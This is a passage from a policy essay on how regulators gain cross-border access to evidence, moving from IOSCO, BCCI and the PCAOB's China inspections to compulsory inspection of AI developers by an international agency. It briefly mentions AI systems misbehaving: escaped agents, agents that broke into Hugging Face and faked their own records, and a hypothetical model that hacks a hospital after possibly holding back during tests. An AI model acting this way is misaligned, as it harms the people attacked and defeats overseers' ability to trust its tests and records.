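| 2005 | New members with the main responsibility for their securities markets must apply and sign |
| 2010 | Existing members get a deadline of 1 January 2013 |
| 28 February 2013 | IOSCO publishes a list of members that have not signed |
| 30 September 2013 | Members on the list can no longer nominate candidates for leadership posts |
| 31 March 2014 | IOSCO asks those already in such posts to step down |
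| 30 June 2014 | They lose their seats on policy committees |
| 30 September 2014 | They lose their votes |

IOSCO aimed the public list at governments and parliaments as well as regulators, because a regulator usually cannot change the law that prevents it from signing. IOSCO also suggested that members be more careful with firms from countries that had not signed, which some members already were. DerivSource reports that India required foreign investors in Indian shares to come from a country whose regulator had signed the memorandum or a similar agreement with India, and Hong Kong expected comparable cooperation from the home countries of foreign companies seeking a listing.

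There is good evidence that countries changed their laws to join IOSCO's MMoU. Andorra and Vietnam both did so before signing in September 2013. It is less clear how much IOSCO's list of non-signatories contributed. When IOSCO published the list, 93 members had already signed and 30 had not, according to Finextra's *Iosco names and shames non-signatories to MMoU on the exchange of information*. Most had therefore joined under earlier pressure. Andorra had another reason to sign, because it had to join IOSCO's network before it could formally adopt the euro. By the end of 2024, only seven of IOSCO's ordinary members had still not signed.

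Silvers found that the SEC was about three times as likely to take enforcement action against a foreign company listed in the United States after the company's home regulator had joined the memorandum. Countries joined at different times, often for political reasons unconnected with their markets, so it is less likely that something else caused the change. But the study counts enforcement cases, not answered requests, and a country willing to sign may also have become more cooperative for other reasons.

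Investors seem to have responded too. *Does Regulatory Cooperation Help Integrate Equity Markets?* (Silvers, 2021) found that cross-border shareholdings between two countries rose by about 11% once both had joined, compared with similar pairs that had not. *Regulatory cooperation and foreign portfolio investment* (Lang, Maffett and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study that Silvers co-wrote, found a shift towards companies also listed in the United States, but no net change in investment between countries. Both results are indirect evidence about access to records, so the finding on enforcement is more useful here.

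### BCCI and the 1992 Basel standards

Mutual assistance fails if no regulator in the other country is watching the firm. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) took advantage of this. Its holding company was in Luxembourg, its two main banking subsidiaries were in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and its managers ran much of the business from London. It operated in about 70 countries, but no supervisor was responsible for the whole group. Until 1987 the two subsidiaries had different auditors, so the bank could hide losses by moving them from one to the other. Regulators closed BCCI in July 1991 after an audit report found fraud on a huge scale.

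A year later the Basel Committee, which brings together bank supervisors from the main financial centres, issued four minimum standards. A capable home authority should supervise every international bank as a whole. A bank should need the consent of both its home and host supervisors before it opens abroad. The home supervisor should have the right to collect information from the bank's foreign offices. If a host country is not satisfied that a bank meets these conditions, it can restrict the bank or refuse to let it open.

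The fourth standard gave host countries a way to enforce the others. A host country could not force Luxembourg to supervise a bank better, but it could keep the bank out without anyone else's consent. The standards were not legally binding, and each country had to give its own supervisor the power to apply them. The United States had already passed such a law in 1991. Under that law the Federal Reserve did not approve a new American branch for a Chinese bank until 2007, when it admitted China Merchants Bank. Weak home supervision could therefore keep a bank from opening branches abroad for many years.

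### Supervisory colleges

A supervisory college is a standing group of the authorities that supervise one international bank. The home supervisor normally chairs it. Members compare what they know about the bank, plan inspections together and prepare for a crisis. The college has no powers of its own, so each member collects information under its national law and shares it under confidentiality agreements.

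The Bank of Credit and Commerce International had a college of supervisors from the late 1980s, but this did not protect its depositors. Each member could see only part of the bank, and their meetings could not make up for the lack of a supervisor responsible for all of it. After the 2008 financial crisis, the G20 governments called for colleges for all major international financial firms. EU law goes further by requiring the supervisors of a bank that operates in several member states to try to agree on its capital requirements. The European Banking Authority can settle some disputes between them.

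Home supervisors sometimes have a reason to keep bad news from the rest of a supervisory college. If a host supervisor hears that a bank is in trouble, it may freeze the bank's local assets to protect local depositors, which makes the trouble worse. A government that discovered a dangerous ability in a model from one of its own developers would have a similar reason to keep quiet, because other countries might ban the model or try to steal it.

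### What AI authorities can share today

The nearest equivalent to IOSCO in AI is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which nine countries and the EU founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members mainly share methods for testing models. In joint exercises, they have run the same tests in different languages and compared the results, at first on models whose weights anyone could download. This cooperation helps members trust one another's findings, but it doesn't give them a right to see a developer's records.

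The British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024. Anthropic agreed to the tests, so neither institute was using legal powers on the other's behalf.

The EU can lawfully share more. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain, but allows them to exchange it with regulators outside the EU where necessary, under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. With one in place, the AI Office could show Japanese officials what OpenAI and Anthropic wrote about the escaped agents. Developers might then answer more cautiously, since they would no longer know which governments would read their replies.

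Article 78 covers information the EU already has. The Commission may demand new information only for the purposes of the AI Act. If Japan suspected a breach of Japanese law and the EU had no concern of its own, the AI Office would probably have no power to demand information for Japan. IOSCO uses its questionnaire to check whether financial regulators can collect information for a foreign regulator when they have no concern of their own. A 1988 US statute lets the SEC use its powers for a foreign regulator even if the conduct under investigation would be legal in the United States.

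The table applies three parts of IOSCO's test to the best-known AI authorities, including CAISI, the American testing body.

| Can it... | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| compel a developer to produce records? | Yes | No | No |
| pass confidential records abroad? | Yes, under a confidentiality arrangement | Presumably only as far as its agreements with developers allow | Presumably the same |
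| compel records solely for a foreign regulator? | Probably not | No | No |

None of the three would pass. South Korea, another member of the network, can demand materials, but on suspicion of a breach of its own law. Most members cannot compel developers to provide anything, so a memorandum between them would mostly commit them to sharing what developers gave voluntarily. IOSCO found a similar problem in its 2025 review of crypto-asset regulation. Many countries were still developing their rules, and authorities made little use of the existing channels for sharing information.

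Record-keeping rules are another gap. The French request in the example works because the law requires brokers to keep enough data to reconstruct every trade. The AI Act requires developers to document their models, but it does not clearly require them to keep full transcripts of their tests. A regulator can therefore use its powers on behalf of a foreign regulator and still obtain nothing useful to send.

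Basel's method would be hard to apply for the same reason. Governments that admitted only models from countries with a capable home regulator would have had to exclude American models in 2026, when no federal law required American developers to open their models to inspectors. A country can easily do without one foreign bank, but few would give up most of the leading AI models to enforce such a rule. A government could, however, apply the rule to a single new model and lose much less.

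### Whether reciprocity would be too weak

Securities regulators help one another partly because each expects to need help. Of the 3,330 requests made in 2016, France made 374, the United States 360 and Britain 329, according to Silvers. Even the regulator of the largest market depends on others, because money from a fraud in New York can end up in a bank almost anywhere.

Most leading AI developers are American, so American officials would receive many requests and send few. An AI network would need the consent of the United States, which would have the least to gain. Pressure like IOSCO's would not help much, because it worked on small countries that wanted to attract investors and keep their votes. The United States could also refuse nearly any request for model access under an exception like IOSCO's for essential national interest.

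The United States would still get something in return. Since August 2026 the EU has been able to compel American developers to produce documents that CAISI can get only by asking. If criminals attacked an American hospital with a model running on servers in Frankfurt, American investigators would need records held in Germany. These benefits are probably smaller than those that led the SEC to join IOSCO's network.

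An AI network would also be easier to build than IOSCO's, because it could reach most of the leading developers through a handful of home states. IOSCO needed more than a hundred regulators because a fraudster can move money to any country outside the network. Silvers warns that as more countries cooperate, firms that want to avoid supervision gain more from moving to the few that do not. A large developer would find such a move harder than a shell company would, because it needs thousands of specialists and very large data centres.

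The objection is therefore much stronger against a worldwide memorandum than against agreements between the few governments that matter most. For those agreements to work, the United States would need a regulator with compulsory powers and a law, like the one governing the SEC, that lets it use those powers on behalf of foreign regulators.

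## How US audit inspectors gained access in China

China's securities regulator joined IOSCO's memorandum in 2007, but for the next 15 years China kept American inspectors from properly examining the auditors of Chinese companies listed in the United States. China gave them access in 2022, after Congress threatened to ban trading in those companies' shares. This is the clearest case of a government reversing a refusal because its companies could lose a foreign market.

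The inspectors work for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that Congress created in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. The SEC oversees it. Any firm that audits a company listed in the United States must register with the PCAOB, wherever the firm is based. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and read the working papers, in which the auditors record what they checked and found.

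### Fifteen years of refusal

China objected that audit papers might contain state secrets and that foreign inspections infringed its sovereignty. Flook (2021), in *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations*, quotes the PCAOB's complaint that Chinese officials insisted on reviewing the papers before inspectors saw them and would give access only under a cooperation agreement. More than 20 other foreign authorities had signed agreements with the PCAOB, some because their laws contained similar requirements. China either did not reach such agreements or did not carry them out.

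American officials first put pressure on the auditors. The SEC brought cases against the Chinese affiliates of the big accounting firms in 2011 and 2012, and four of them paid $500,000 each to settle in 2015. But the firms risked punishment in China if they handed over audit papers without permission, and fining them put almost no pressure on the Chinese government.

A 2013 agreement on sharing documents for investigations also failed. The board later added a note to its announcement (PCAOB, 2013) that China had not cooperated enough for it to get documents and testimony in time. A trial inspection programme in 2016 and 2017 did not solve the problem either. China maintained that there had been many successful cases of cooperation, according to *U.S. and China Sign Historic Agreement on Audit Firm Supervision* (Ho, 2022).

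### A countdown to a trading ban

In 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, admitted that it had invented much of its sales. That December Congress passed the *Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act*, which threatened penalties for the listed companies instead of their auditors.

Each year the PCAOB decides whether a foreign government is preventing complete inspections. If so, the SEC names every listed company that used an auditor the PCAOB could not inspect. Under the original act, once the SEC had named a company for three years in a row, it "shall prohibit" trading in the company's shares, both on exchanges and over the counter. The SEC cannot spare a company for diplomatic reasons.

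A company can end the ban by hiring an auditor that the board has inspected. If the SEC then names the company again, the ban returns after a single year and lasts at least five years.

In December 2021 the board found that it could not inspect firms in mainland China or Hong Kong. According to PCAOB (2021), 15 of those firms had recently signed audit reports for 191 listed companies, worth about $1.9 trillion in total. That figure includes shares traded outside the United States, so it overstates the value of the shares a ban would have directly affected. The SEC later named 174 companies, including Alibaba and Baidu.

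The SEC named the first five companies in March 2022, and an index of Chinese shares traded in New York fell by about 10% in a day. Within a week, the Chinese government said publicly that it was working with American regulators on a cooperation plan. In April it published draft rules that dropped a requirement that Chinese officials carry out most on-site inspections. Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* (2022) notes that the first trading bans could have come in 2024.

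China also faced a possible earlier deadline, because the Senate had voted in June 2021 to shorten the countdown from three years to two, which would have allowed bans in 2023. Congress enacted the change on 29 December 2022, after China had given access, so it mainly affects any future refusal. According to the SEC's *Staff Statement on the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act*, the amended act also covers obstruction by any foreign authority, not only one in a place where the audit firm has an office.

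### What the agreement gave each side

The PCAOB signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry on 26 August 2022. The two governments did not publish the text. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) on the agreement lists three rights:

- to choose which firms and audits to inspect, without consulting Chinese officials;
- to see complete working papers and keep information as needed;
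- to interview and take testimony from anyone who worked on the audits.

Inspectors could view some restricted material, such as personal data, but could keep it only if they needed it to support their findings. China could not black out anything.

Chinese officials described the agreement differently. According to CGTN's *Chinese authorities sign agreement with U.S. on audit oversight* (2022), the two sides would coordinate inspection plans in advance, American inspectors would get documents through the Chinese regulator, and Chinese officials would take part in interviews. Both accounts can be true, because the board got the substance of what it wanted while China kept a formal role that let it present the arrangement as cooperation between equals.

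China also had ways to limit what the audit papers would reveal. Its regulator stressed that listed companies were responsible for protecting sensitive information, and Davis Polk expected the companies to help decide whether material they gave their auditors contained state secrets. Even with complete access to an auditor's papers, inspectors cannot see information the auditor never received. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, had announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange.

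### Nine weeks in Hong Kong

The board tested the agreement before accepting that China had changed its position. From September to November 2022, it sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong, where they inspected KPMG's mainland Chinese firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. They deliberately chose the kinds of audits that China had previously closed to them, including audits of large state-owned companies.

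Inspectors began with five audits and added three, one of them because of a firm's disclosure on the first day. They read thousands of pages and requested two large transfers of documents to test whether China would meet the deadlines, which it did. According to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022), Chinese officials withheld nothing and arranged every interview the board requested. On 15 December the board withdrew its finding of obstruction, which stopped the countdown to a trading ban.

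In results published in May 2023, inspectors reported serious deficiencies in all four audits they reviewed at KPMG's firm and three of the four at PwC's. In each of these audits, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors chose the eight audits partly for their risk, so the results do not show how good Chinese auditing is in general, and the board said it had found similar numbers of problems in first inspections elsewhere. But the two firms audited 40% of the relevant companies by market value, according to Thomson Reuters' *U.S. Inspections Show Unacceptable Rates of Problems*.

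Access also led to penalties. In November 2023 the PCAOB fined PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms a total of $7 million after staff shared answers to internal training tests.

### The agreement since 2023

The agreement has stayed in place through large changes at the PCAOB. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the proposal. The SEC replaced most of the board's members in early 2026 and appointed Demetrios Logothetis as chairman. In June he announced plans to revamp inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*).

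In October 2026 Logothetis became the first head of the board to visit mainland China since the agreement. He watched inspectors at work in Shanghai, whereas the 2022 inspections took place in Hong Kong. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) links the trip to growing scrutiny of the agreement in Washington, and Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that the American side called continued full access essential. Neither article reports a new refusal of access.

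If China refused again, the SEC would have to ban trading, but only once the board had made a formal finding. That finding is a matter of judgement, and the SEC appoints the board's members. An administration that wanted a trade deal with China could press them to accept less than complete access.

### Why the threat worked

The PCAOB's chair at the time credited the act for the access. The timing supports this, although she had an interest in presenting the result as a triumph. Years of negotiation and cases against auditors had achieved little, but inspectors gained access within two years of the act. China may also have wanted to reassure foreign investors in a bad year for its economy, but the prospect of a ban was one of their worries.

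Several conditions made the threat effective. The companies at risk were very valuable, and some had done nothing to obstruct inspectors. China gave up relatively little by granting access, because audit papers mostly concern accounts and it could take its most sensitive companies off American exchanges. The law also set a date that neither side's diplomats could postpone.

The United States could also carry out the threat without great harm to itself, since American investors could buy other shares. Finally, China knew that compliance would end the threat, and the board withdrew its finding within weeks of completing its tests. Iraq had no such assurance in the 1990s, when the United States said that disarmament alone should not end sanctions.

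### An American developer facing the EU

When an American developer itself refuses access, the EU's task is in one respect easier than the PCAOB's was, because the EU has to persuade a company that wants European customers rather than get a government to reverse its policy. OpenAI quickly changed ChatGPT after blocking the service in Italy, which suggests that losing even one large European country can matter to a developer.

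Access is much harder to obtain if Washington forbids it. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model, but the AI Act gives it no power to exclude other American developers because their government obstructed an evaluation. The US audit law threatened all 174 companies that the SEC had named with a trading ban, which gave many businesses a reason to want Beijing to compromise. An EU law that copied this threat would invite American retaliation, for example through tariffs.

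Giving way would also be riskier, because a model that can break into well-defended networks is far more dangerous in the wrong hands than audit papers are. Washington might still allow supervised remote testing.

The EU has no automatic deadline either. The Commission can choose whether to restrict a model, so a developer can keep hoping for a settlement. A two-year countdown like the American one would not help much, because a developer could release several new models in that time. A useful deadline would probably have to be weeks long and apply to the developer's next release, so that replacing the model did not restart it.

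Carrying out the threat would also hurt Europeans, because a hospital or bank that has built its software around an American model cannot replace it as easily as an investor can replace a share.

### A Chinese developer facing the United States

The United States could exclude a Chinese developer with much less harm to itself, because American customers have strong domestic models to choose from. But the developer might not lose much. Several leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, publish their models' weights, and banning a developer would not remove copies Americans have already downloaded.

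American officials do not need China's permission to test those published models, and CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's in 2025. They would need the developer's help to see training records, internal test results or unreleased models. These are more sensitive than financial accounts. Training records, for example, could show which chips a developer used, and American export controls restrict which chips it may buy. Under China's Data Security Law, the developer would need the Chinese government's approval to give any of this material to American law-enforcement officials.

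Congress could again threaten to delist some AI developers. Alibaba and Baidu both develop AI models and were among the companies the SEC named in 2022, and Congress could make their American listings depend on inspections of their AI as well as their audits. The threat would be weaker now for Alibaba, which made its Hong Kong listing a primary one in 2024, and it would not apply to DeepSeek, which has no American listing.

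Congress could also set a fixed deadline, as it did for audits, but it would be harder to convince China that granting access would keep the US market open. Several American states banned DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025 over worries about data security and Chinese influence, which an inspection of its training records would not have settled. If Beijing expects the United States to shut out Chinese models whatever inspectors find, it has little reason to admit the inspectors.

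## How an international AI agency could gain compulsory access through its member states

An international AI agency would have no police, no courts and no market from which to exclude developers, so any compulsory access would have to come through its member states. They could provide it in at least six ways, and a hypothetical case shows how these differ.

Suppose a firm has its headquarters in state H, trained its model in a rented data centre in state D, and sells it in state M, where a port uses it to schedule ships. The model breaks into a nearby hospital's network, using a kind of attack that it failed to carry out in the firm's published tests. The tests may have been poor, the model may have held back during them, or the firm may have known about the capability and kept quiet.

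The agency wants a version of the model without safeguards, the full transcripts of the firm's tests, and the training records. The model and transcripts are in state H. The company that runs the data centre in state D has records of how many chips the firm used and for how long. State M's authorities can collect the logs from the port and the hospital. All three states are members of the agency, but H earns a lot from the firm and would rather not embarrass it.

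### A treaty right with implementing statutes

Under the first route, the states promise in a treaty to admit inspectors, and each passes a statute that binds firms on its territory. The agency sends its request to the national authorities of H and D. H's authority orders the firm to give inspectors the model and the transcripts, and D's authority orders the data-centre company to hand over its records. If the treaty copied the deadlines of the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors would get access within about six days.

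H could block only its own half, for example if a judge refused a warrant or the government invoked a national security exception. If D's records revealed a large training run that the firm had never mentioned, H would find its refusal much harder to defend.

### Certification of whole jurisdictions

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states instead of firms or models. Member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, compares this arrangement to the bodies that oversee civil aviation and shipping.

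In the invented case, the agency would ask whether H's regulator had the power to get the evidence and had used it, and would send nothing to the firm itself. If not, H could lose its certificate, and M would have to stop importing the firm's model and everything else made with H's AI. All of H's exporters would then have a reason to want better laws, as Chinese companies did when Congress threatened to delist them.

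The threat is hard for M to carry out. M would have to give up every model from H, and its customs officers would have to work out which goods contain uncertified AI, when a great many do. Certification is therefore better suited to getting H to pass the statute that the first route needs than to investigating one hospital break-in. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, is an encouraging precedent, because many states that are not full members adopt its standards in their own interest.

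### Mutual assistance between regulators

M's regulator could instead ask its counterparts in H and D to use their own powers, as securities regulators do for each other. The agency would write the standard agreement and, like IOSCO, check each regulator's legal powers before that regulator joined.

The agency might never see the evidence, because H would send the records to M's regulator for M's investigation, and M would probably need H's consent to pass them on. The AI Act creates a similar problem in the EU. It lets the Commission share confidential information with the regulators of non-EU countries, and an international agency does not literally fit that description. H could also refuse on grounds of national interest, or delay.

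### Agency staff inside a regulator that already has powers

If M were an EU country, the agency could lend its specialists to the AI Office, which may use outside experts when it tests a model. The demand would come from a regulator the firm already has to obey, so nobody would need to negotiate a treaty.

This route would be the quickest to set up, and it would help an office with too few people able to test the most capable models. But the experts would have to keep what they learned confidential, even from their own employer. The agency and the Commission would need to agree beforehand on which findings could go back to the agency. The firm could also challenge the order in court, and H could block it with an export order like the American one of June 2026.

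### Conditions on chips

States that control the supply of advanced chips could require buyers to accept inspection. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that states should be allowed to import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their rules for developers. Governments could also stop a developer that refuses oversight from accumulating large numbers of chips.

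An export licence could require the data-centre company in D to admit inspectors at a day's notice. Since the company would have consented when it bought the chips, this could be the fastest route. But the inspectors would see hardware and computing records, which reveal little about what the model can do. The threat of refusing a new licence also affects only future purchases, because chips already in D will keep working without one. If the chips come from H, the agency needs H's agreement to put pressure on H's own firm.

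### A Security Council mandate

The Security Council could order H and D to give access, and all UN members would have to comply. Some governments could carry out the order without a new statute. Britain's United Nations Act 1946, for example, lets ministers put the Council's non-military measures into effect by decree. But such an order is plausible only if neither H nor a close ally of H has a veto.

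### The six routes compared

The table counts days from the agency's request and assumes the necessary laws already exist, except under certification. The figures are estimates based on older systems, because nobody has used any of these routes on an AI model.

| Route | Who receives the demand | Days to access | Who can block it | What inspectors see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty and statutes | Authorities in H and D, then the firm and the data-centre company | About 6 | H's government or courts, for anything in H | The model, transcripts, staff and computing records |
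| Certification | H's government | Over 600 if H has to change its law | H, at a cost to its exporters, or members unwilling to close their markets | H's laws and its regulator's files |
| Mutual assistance | Regulators in H and D, then the firms | No deadline, so probably weeks or months | The regulator in H or D | Copies of records and statements, and the model only if H's law allows |
| Seconded staff | The firm, from M's regulator | At least 30 | H, through export controls, or M's courts | Documents and the model, but not premises |
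| Chip conditions | The data-centre company | 1 or 2 | The exporting state or D | Chips, power use and computing records |
| Security Council | Governments of H and D, then the firms | About 19 | Any permanent member | Whatever the resolution lists |

The certification figure comes from the Chinese audit dispute, in which inspectors got access 21 months after Congress passed its law. The Security Council figure is the time between resolution 1441 and the inspectors' return to Iraq in 2002. The thirty-day figure for seconded staff is optimistic, given how slowly the AI Office has moved towards its first order for model access.

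If H is determined to refuse, the agency still has D's records, M's logs and whatever M's regulator can get from the firm. That may be enough to establish that the firm's published tests were wrong, but probably not to find out what else the model can do, because that requires testing it.

### What delay does to digital evidence

Uranium particles can outlast the demolition of a building, as they did in Iran, but no comparable trace remains when a firm deletes a file and its backups. A firm may also delete evidence without meaning to hide it. Suppose it automatically erases its logs after 30 days, and the agency learns of the break-in on day 15. If the agency sends its request the next day, it would get the logs through the treaty route on about day 22. Seconded staff would get access on day 46 at the earliest, more than two weeks after the firm had erased them.

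The model would change too, because a responsible firm would retrain it or add new filters within days of the break-in. It would be wrong to make the firm wait for inspectors, but tests of the repaired version would reveal little about the one that attacked the hospital unless the firm had kept a copy.

Altered records are harder to notice than deleted ones, and the firm may not be the one that altered them. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face faked some of their own records.

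The 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime partly addresses the risk of deletion. It lets one country ask another to have data preserved immediately, for at least 60 days, while it prepares a full request. The United States and most EU countries are members, but China is not. The convention serves criminal investigations, so an AI agency would need a similar power for safety incidents. Preserving data does not disclose it, so a firm has much less reason to fight a preservation order than a demand for access.

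The firm could send the agency a hash of its logs every night. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes completely if anyone edits a single character. The agency could not read the logs from the hash, but inspectors could later use it to check whether anyone had changed them. Inspectors could not tell from a hash whether a log was accurate when the firm made it. For that, they would have to compare the log with records the firm does not control, such as the data centre's in D and the port's in M.

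### What governments and researchers have proposed

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that sets out compulsory access in more detail than the other main proposals. The treaty was drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental tasks.

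The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ computing operations, which is less than developers used for some well-known models in 2025. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer's government would have to report all the training code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The treaty's technical body could then demand copies of the model at any stage. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) could operate only in declared facilities under continuous monitoring.

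For suspected cheating elsewhere, the draft treaty allows challenge inspections, with access within 24 hours and at most 20 inspections a year in each country. Its Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, must approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could apparently veto an inspection of itself. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspections go ahead by default.

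Routine monitoring is the stronger part of the draft because it does not need a vote for each visit. To reach private firms and researchers, the draft requires each state to have an agency that can penalise forbidden research, and it cites the 1998 US chemical weapons statute as a precedent for binding industry. Scher and colleagues concede that there is no political will for the agreement yet, and propose building up to it in stages.

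*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is much more tentative. It proposes an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would set standards, help states adopt them, and "possibly" monitor compliance. Monitoring could range from states' own reports to inspections of large data centres, so compulsory access is only an option in the plan. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to be harder to reach as monitoring becomes more intrusive. Belfield also includes inspections, but only as trials in the fifth and last phase of building his agency.

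Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board. According to *G7 leaders and tech CEOs look for common front on AI standards* (Hemmadi, 2026), the idea came up at a G7 meeting in June 2026, where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a forum for setting common standards and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared it to the Financial Stability Board. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind reportedly wanted the United States to lead any such effort.

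In September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the proposed global tech stability board would evaluate models before their release (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). On 3 December he said the board needed to exist very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026). He has not publicly described a power to compel developers.

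The comparison with the Financial Stability Board (FSB) suggests that a Canadian-style board would have no compulsory powers of its own. The FSB coordinates national authorities and promotes common policies (FSB 2026), and its charter creates no legal obligations. The new board could test models before release only if developers or their governments handed them over. That could work well if its members had compulsory powers at home.

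Finland and Norway have proposed an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Signatories from 29 countries and the European Commission have backed the idea, according to *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access* (Bello, 2026). Bello points out that states cannot act together on a threshold unless they have defined it and know that a model has crossed it, which is an argument for also giving the institution access rights.

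On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that accountability must reach the companies, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). As far as these reports show, he did not ask for a right of inspection in either speech, though independent testing might eventually require compulsory access.

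The main obstacle to all of these plans is getting American support. In September, 20 countries called for stronger oversight of AI while the United States rejected regulation, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). Uuk reports that the EU has renewed its push for a global agreement since the midterm elections, hoping that a weakened President Trump will be more open to one.

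### Whether the nuclear model fits

Researchers who want an international AI agency often call it an "IAEA for AI". *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of their work, found that most analyses also stress the differences between nuclear technology and AI.

Private firms develop nearly all the leading AI models, while the IAEA deals with governments. This difference is a fairly weak objection to the comparison, because chemical weapons inspectors have long visited private plants under national statutes. AI inspectors would also deal with far fewer firms, five to ten by Belfield's estimate.

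A more serious difference is that inspectors can weigh uranium but have no agreed way to measure a dangerous ability in an AI model. Bello describes how researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai concluded in 2024 that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a "red line" for copying themselves. The Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had. An agency could not report a state to the Security Council on such conflicting evidence. Model weights are also easy to copy, so inspectors who find one copy cannot be sure there are no others.

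Supporters reply that the chips are physical even if the model is not. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a chip register to the IAEA's accounts of nuclear material, and monitoring electricity use to environmental sampling. Chips may even be easier to track than nuclear equipment. Belfield notes that each type of equipment on the nuclear suppliers' control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

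Counting chips is a good way to find secret training runs, but it may not remain so for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold each year, or 243-fold over five years. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would then need about 4 × 10²³, which 16 H100 chips could perform in about ten months. This is why their draft also restricts research on more efficient training. Counting chips would not help in the hospital case either, since everyone already knew that the firm had trained the model.

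The last objection is that powerful states could limit the agency's access. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states choose what to open to the IAEA, and they include the two countries with most of the leading AI developers. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes that states with a Security Council veto can also shield their allies, and suggests that AI rules should prevent this, but the states with vetoes would have to accept those rules.

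AI gives other countries some leverage that nuclear technology did not, because a country where an AI firm sells its products can put pressure on the firm directly. The countries where AI firms are based may also want to inspect one another. If the United States and China came to fear each other's secret projects more than each other's inspectors, the small number of these home countries would make an agreement easier to negotiate.

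### The minimum clauses of a workable statute

Compulsory access through a treaty depends on each member state's statute. The clauses below address the main points where older systems failed or stalled.

1. This law applies to every firm that trains a model above the treaty's current threshold in this country, or offers one here, and to every company that stores the firm's models or records or supplies its computing power.
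2. The firm must keep its training records, its test transcripts and a copy of every version of the model that it releases or uses internally for three years, and send the agency a hash of new records every day.
3. When the national authority gives notice, the firm must stop all deletion of relevant records immediately, even if it intends to challenge the request.
4. The national authority must act on the agency's request within 24 hours. It does not need to suspect a breach of this country's own law.
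5. The firm must provide records within three days and remote access to the model within five. This includes a version without safeguards and permission to fine-tune it. It must let inspectors enter its premises and question staff.
6. The firm may ask a judge to review the request. The judge must rule within two days, and may consider only whether the treaty allows the request and whether its scope is reasonable.
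7. Export controls and secrecy laws do not prevent the firm from giving accredited inspectors what this law requires. The weights stay on the firm's servers unless the firm agrees otherwise.
8. The national authority may pass the evidence to the agency. An inspector who leaks a firm's secrets commits a crime, and the state compensates the firm.
9. A firm that refuses access pays a daily penalty, set as a share of its worldwide turnover, until it complies. Destroying evidence after a notice is a crime for the managers responsible.
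10. The government may exclude only military systems that it has listed with the agency in advance, and must offer another way to settle the agency's concern.

The periods are suggestions, and legislators could reasonably lengthen some of them. Clause 3 matters most if they do, because the evidence will still exist after a month in court if the firm has preserved everything.

The United States would probably find clauses 7 and 10 hardest to accept, because they would limit powers that the President has used or that Congress has expressly given him. D and M could still pass the statute without H. In the hospital case, the firm would then have to give M access to the model, because it sells the model there, and the data-centre company would have to give D its records. H could still forbid the firm to comply, since clause 7 in M's law cannot lift H's export controls. M would then have to decide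 whether to fine the firm for obeying its own government.
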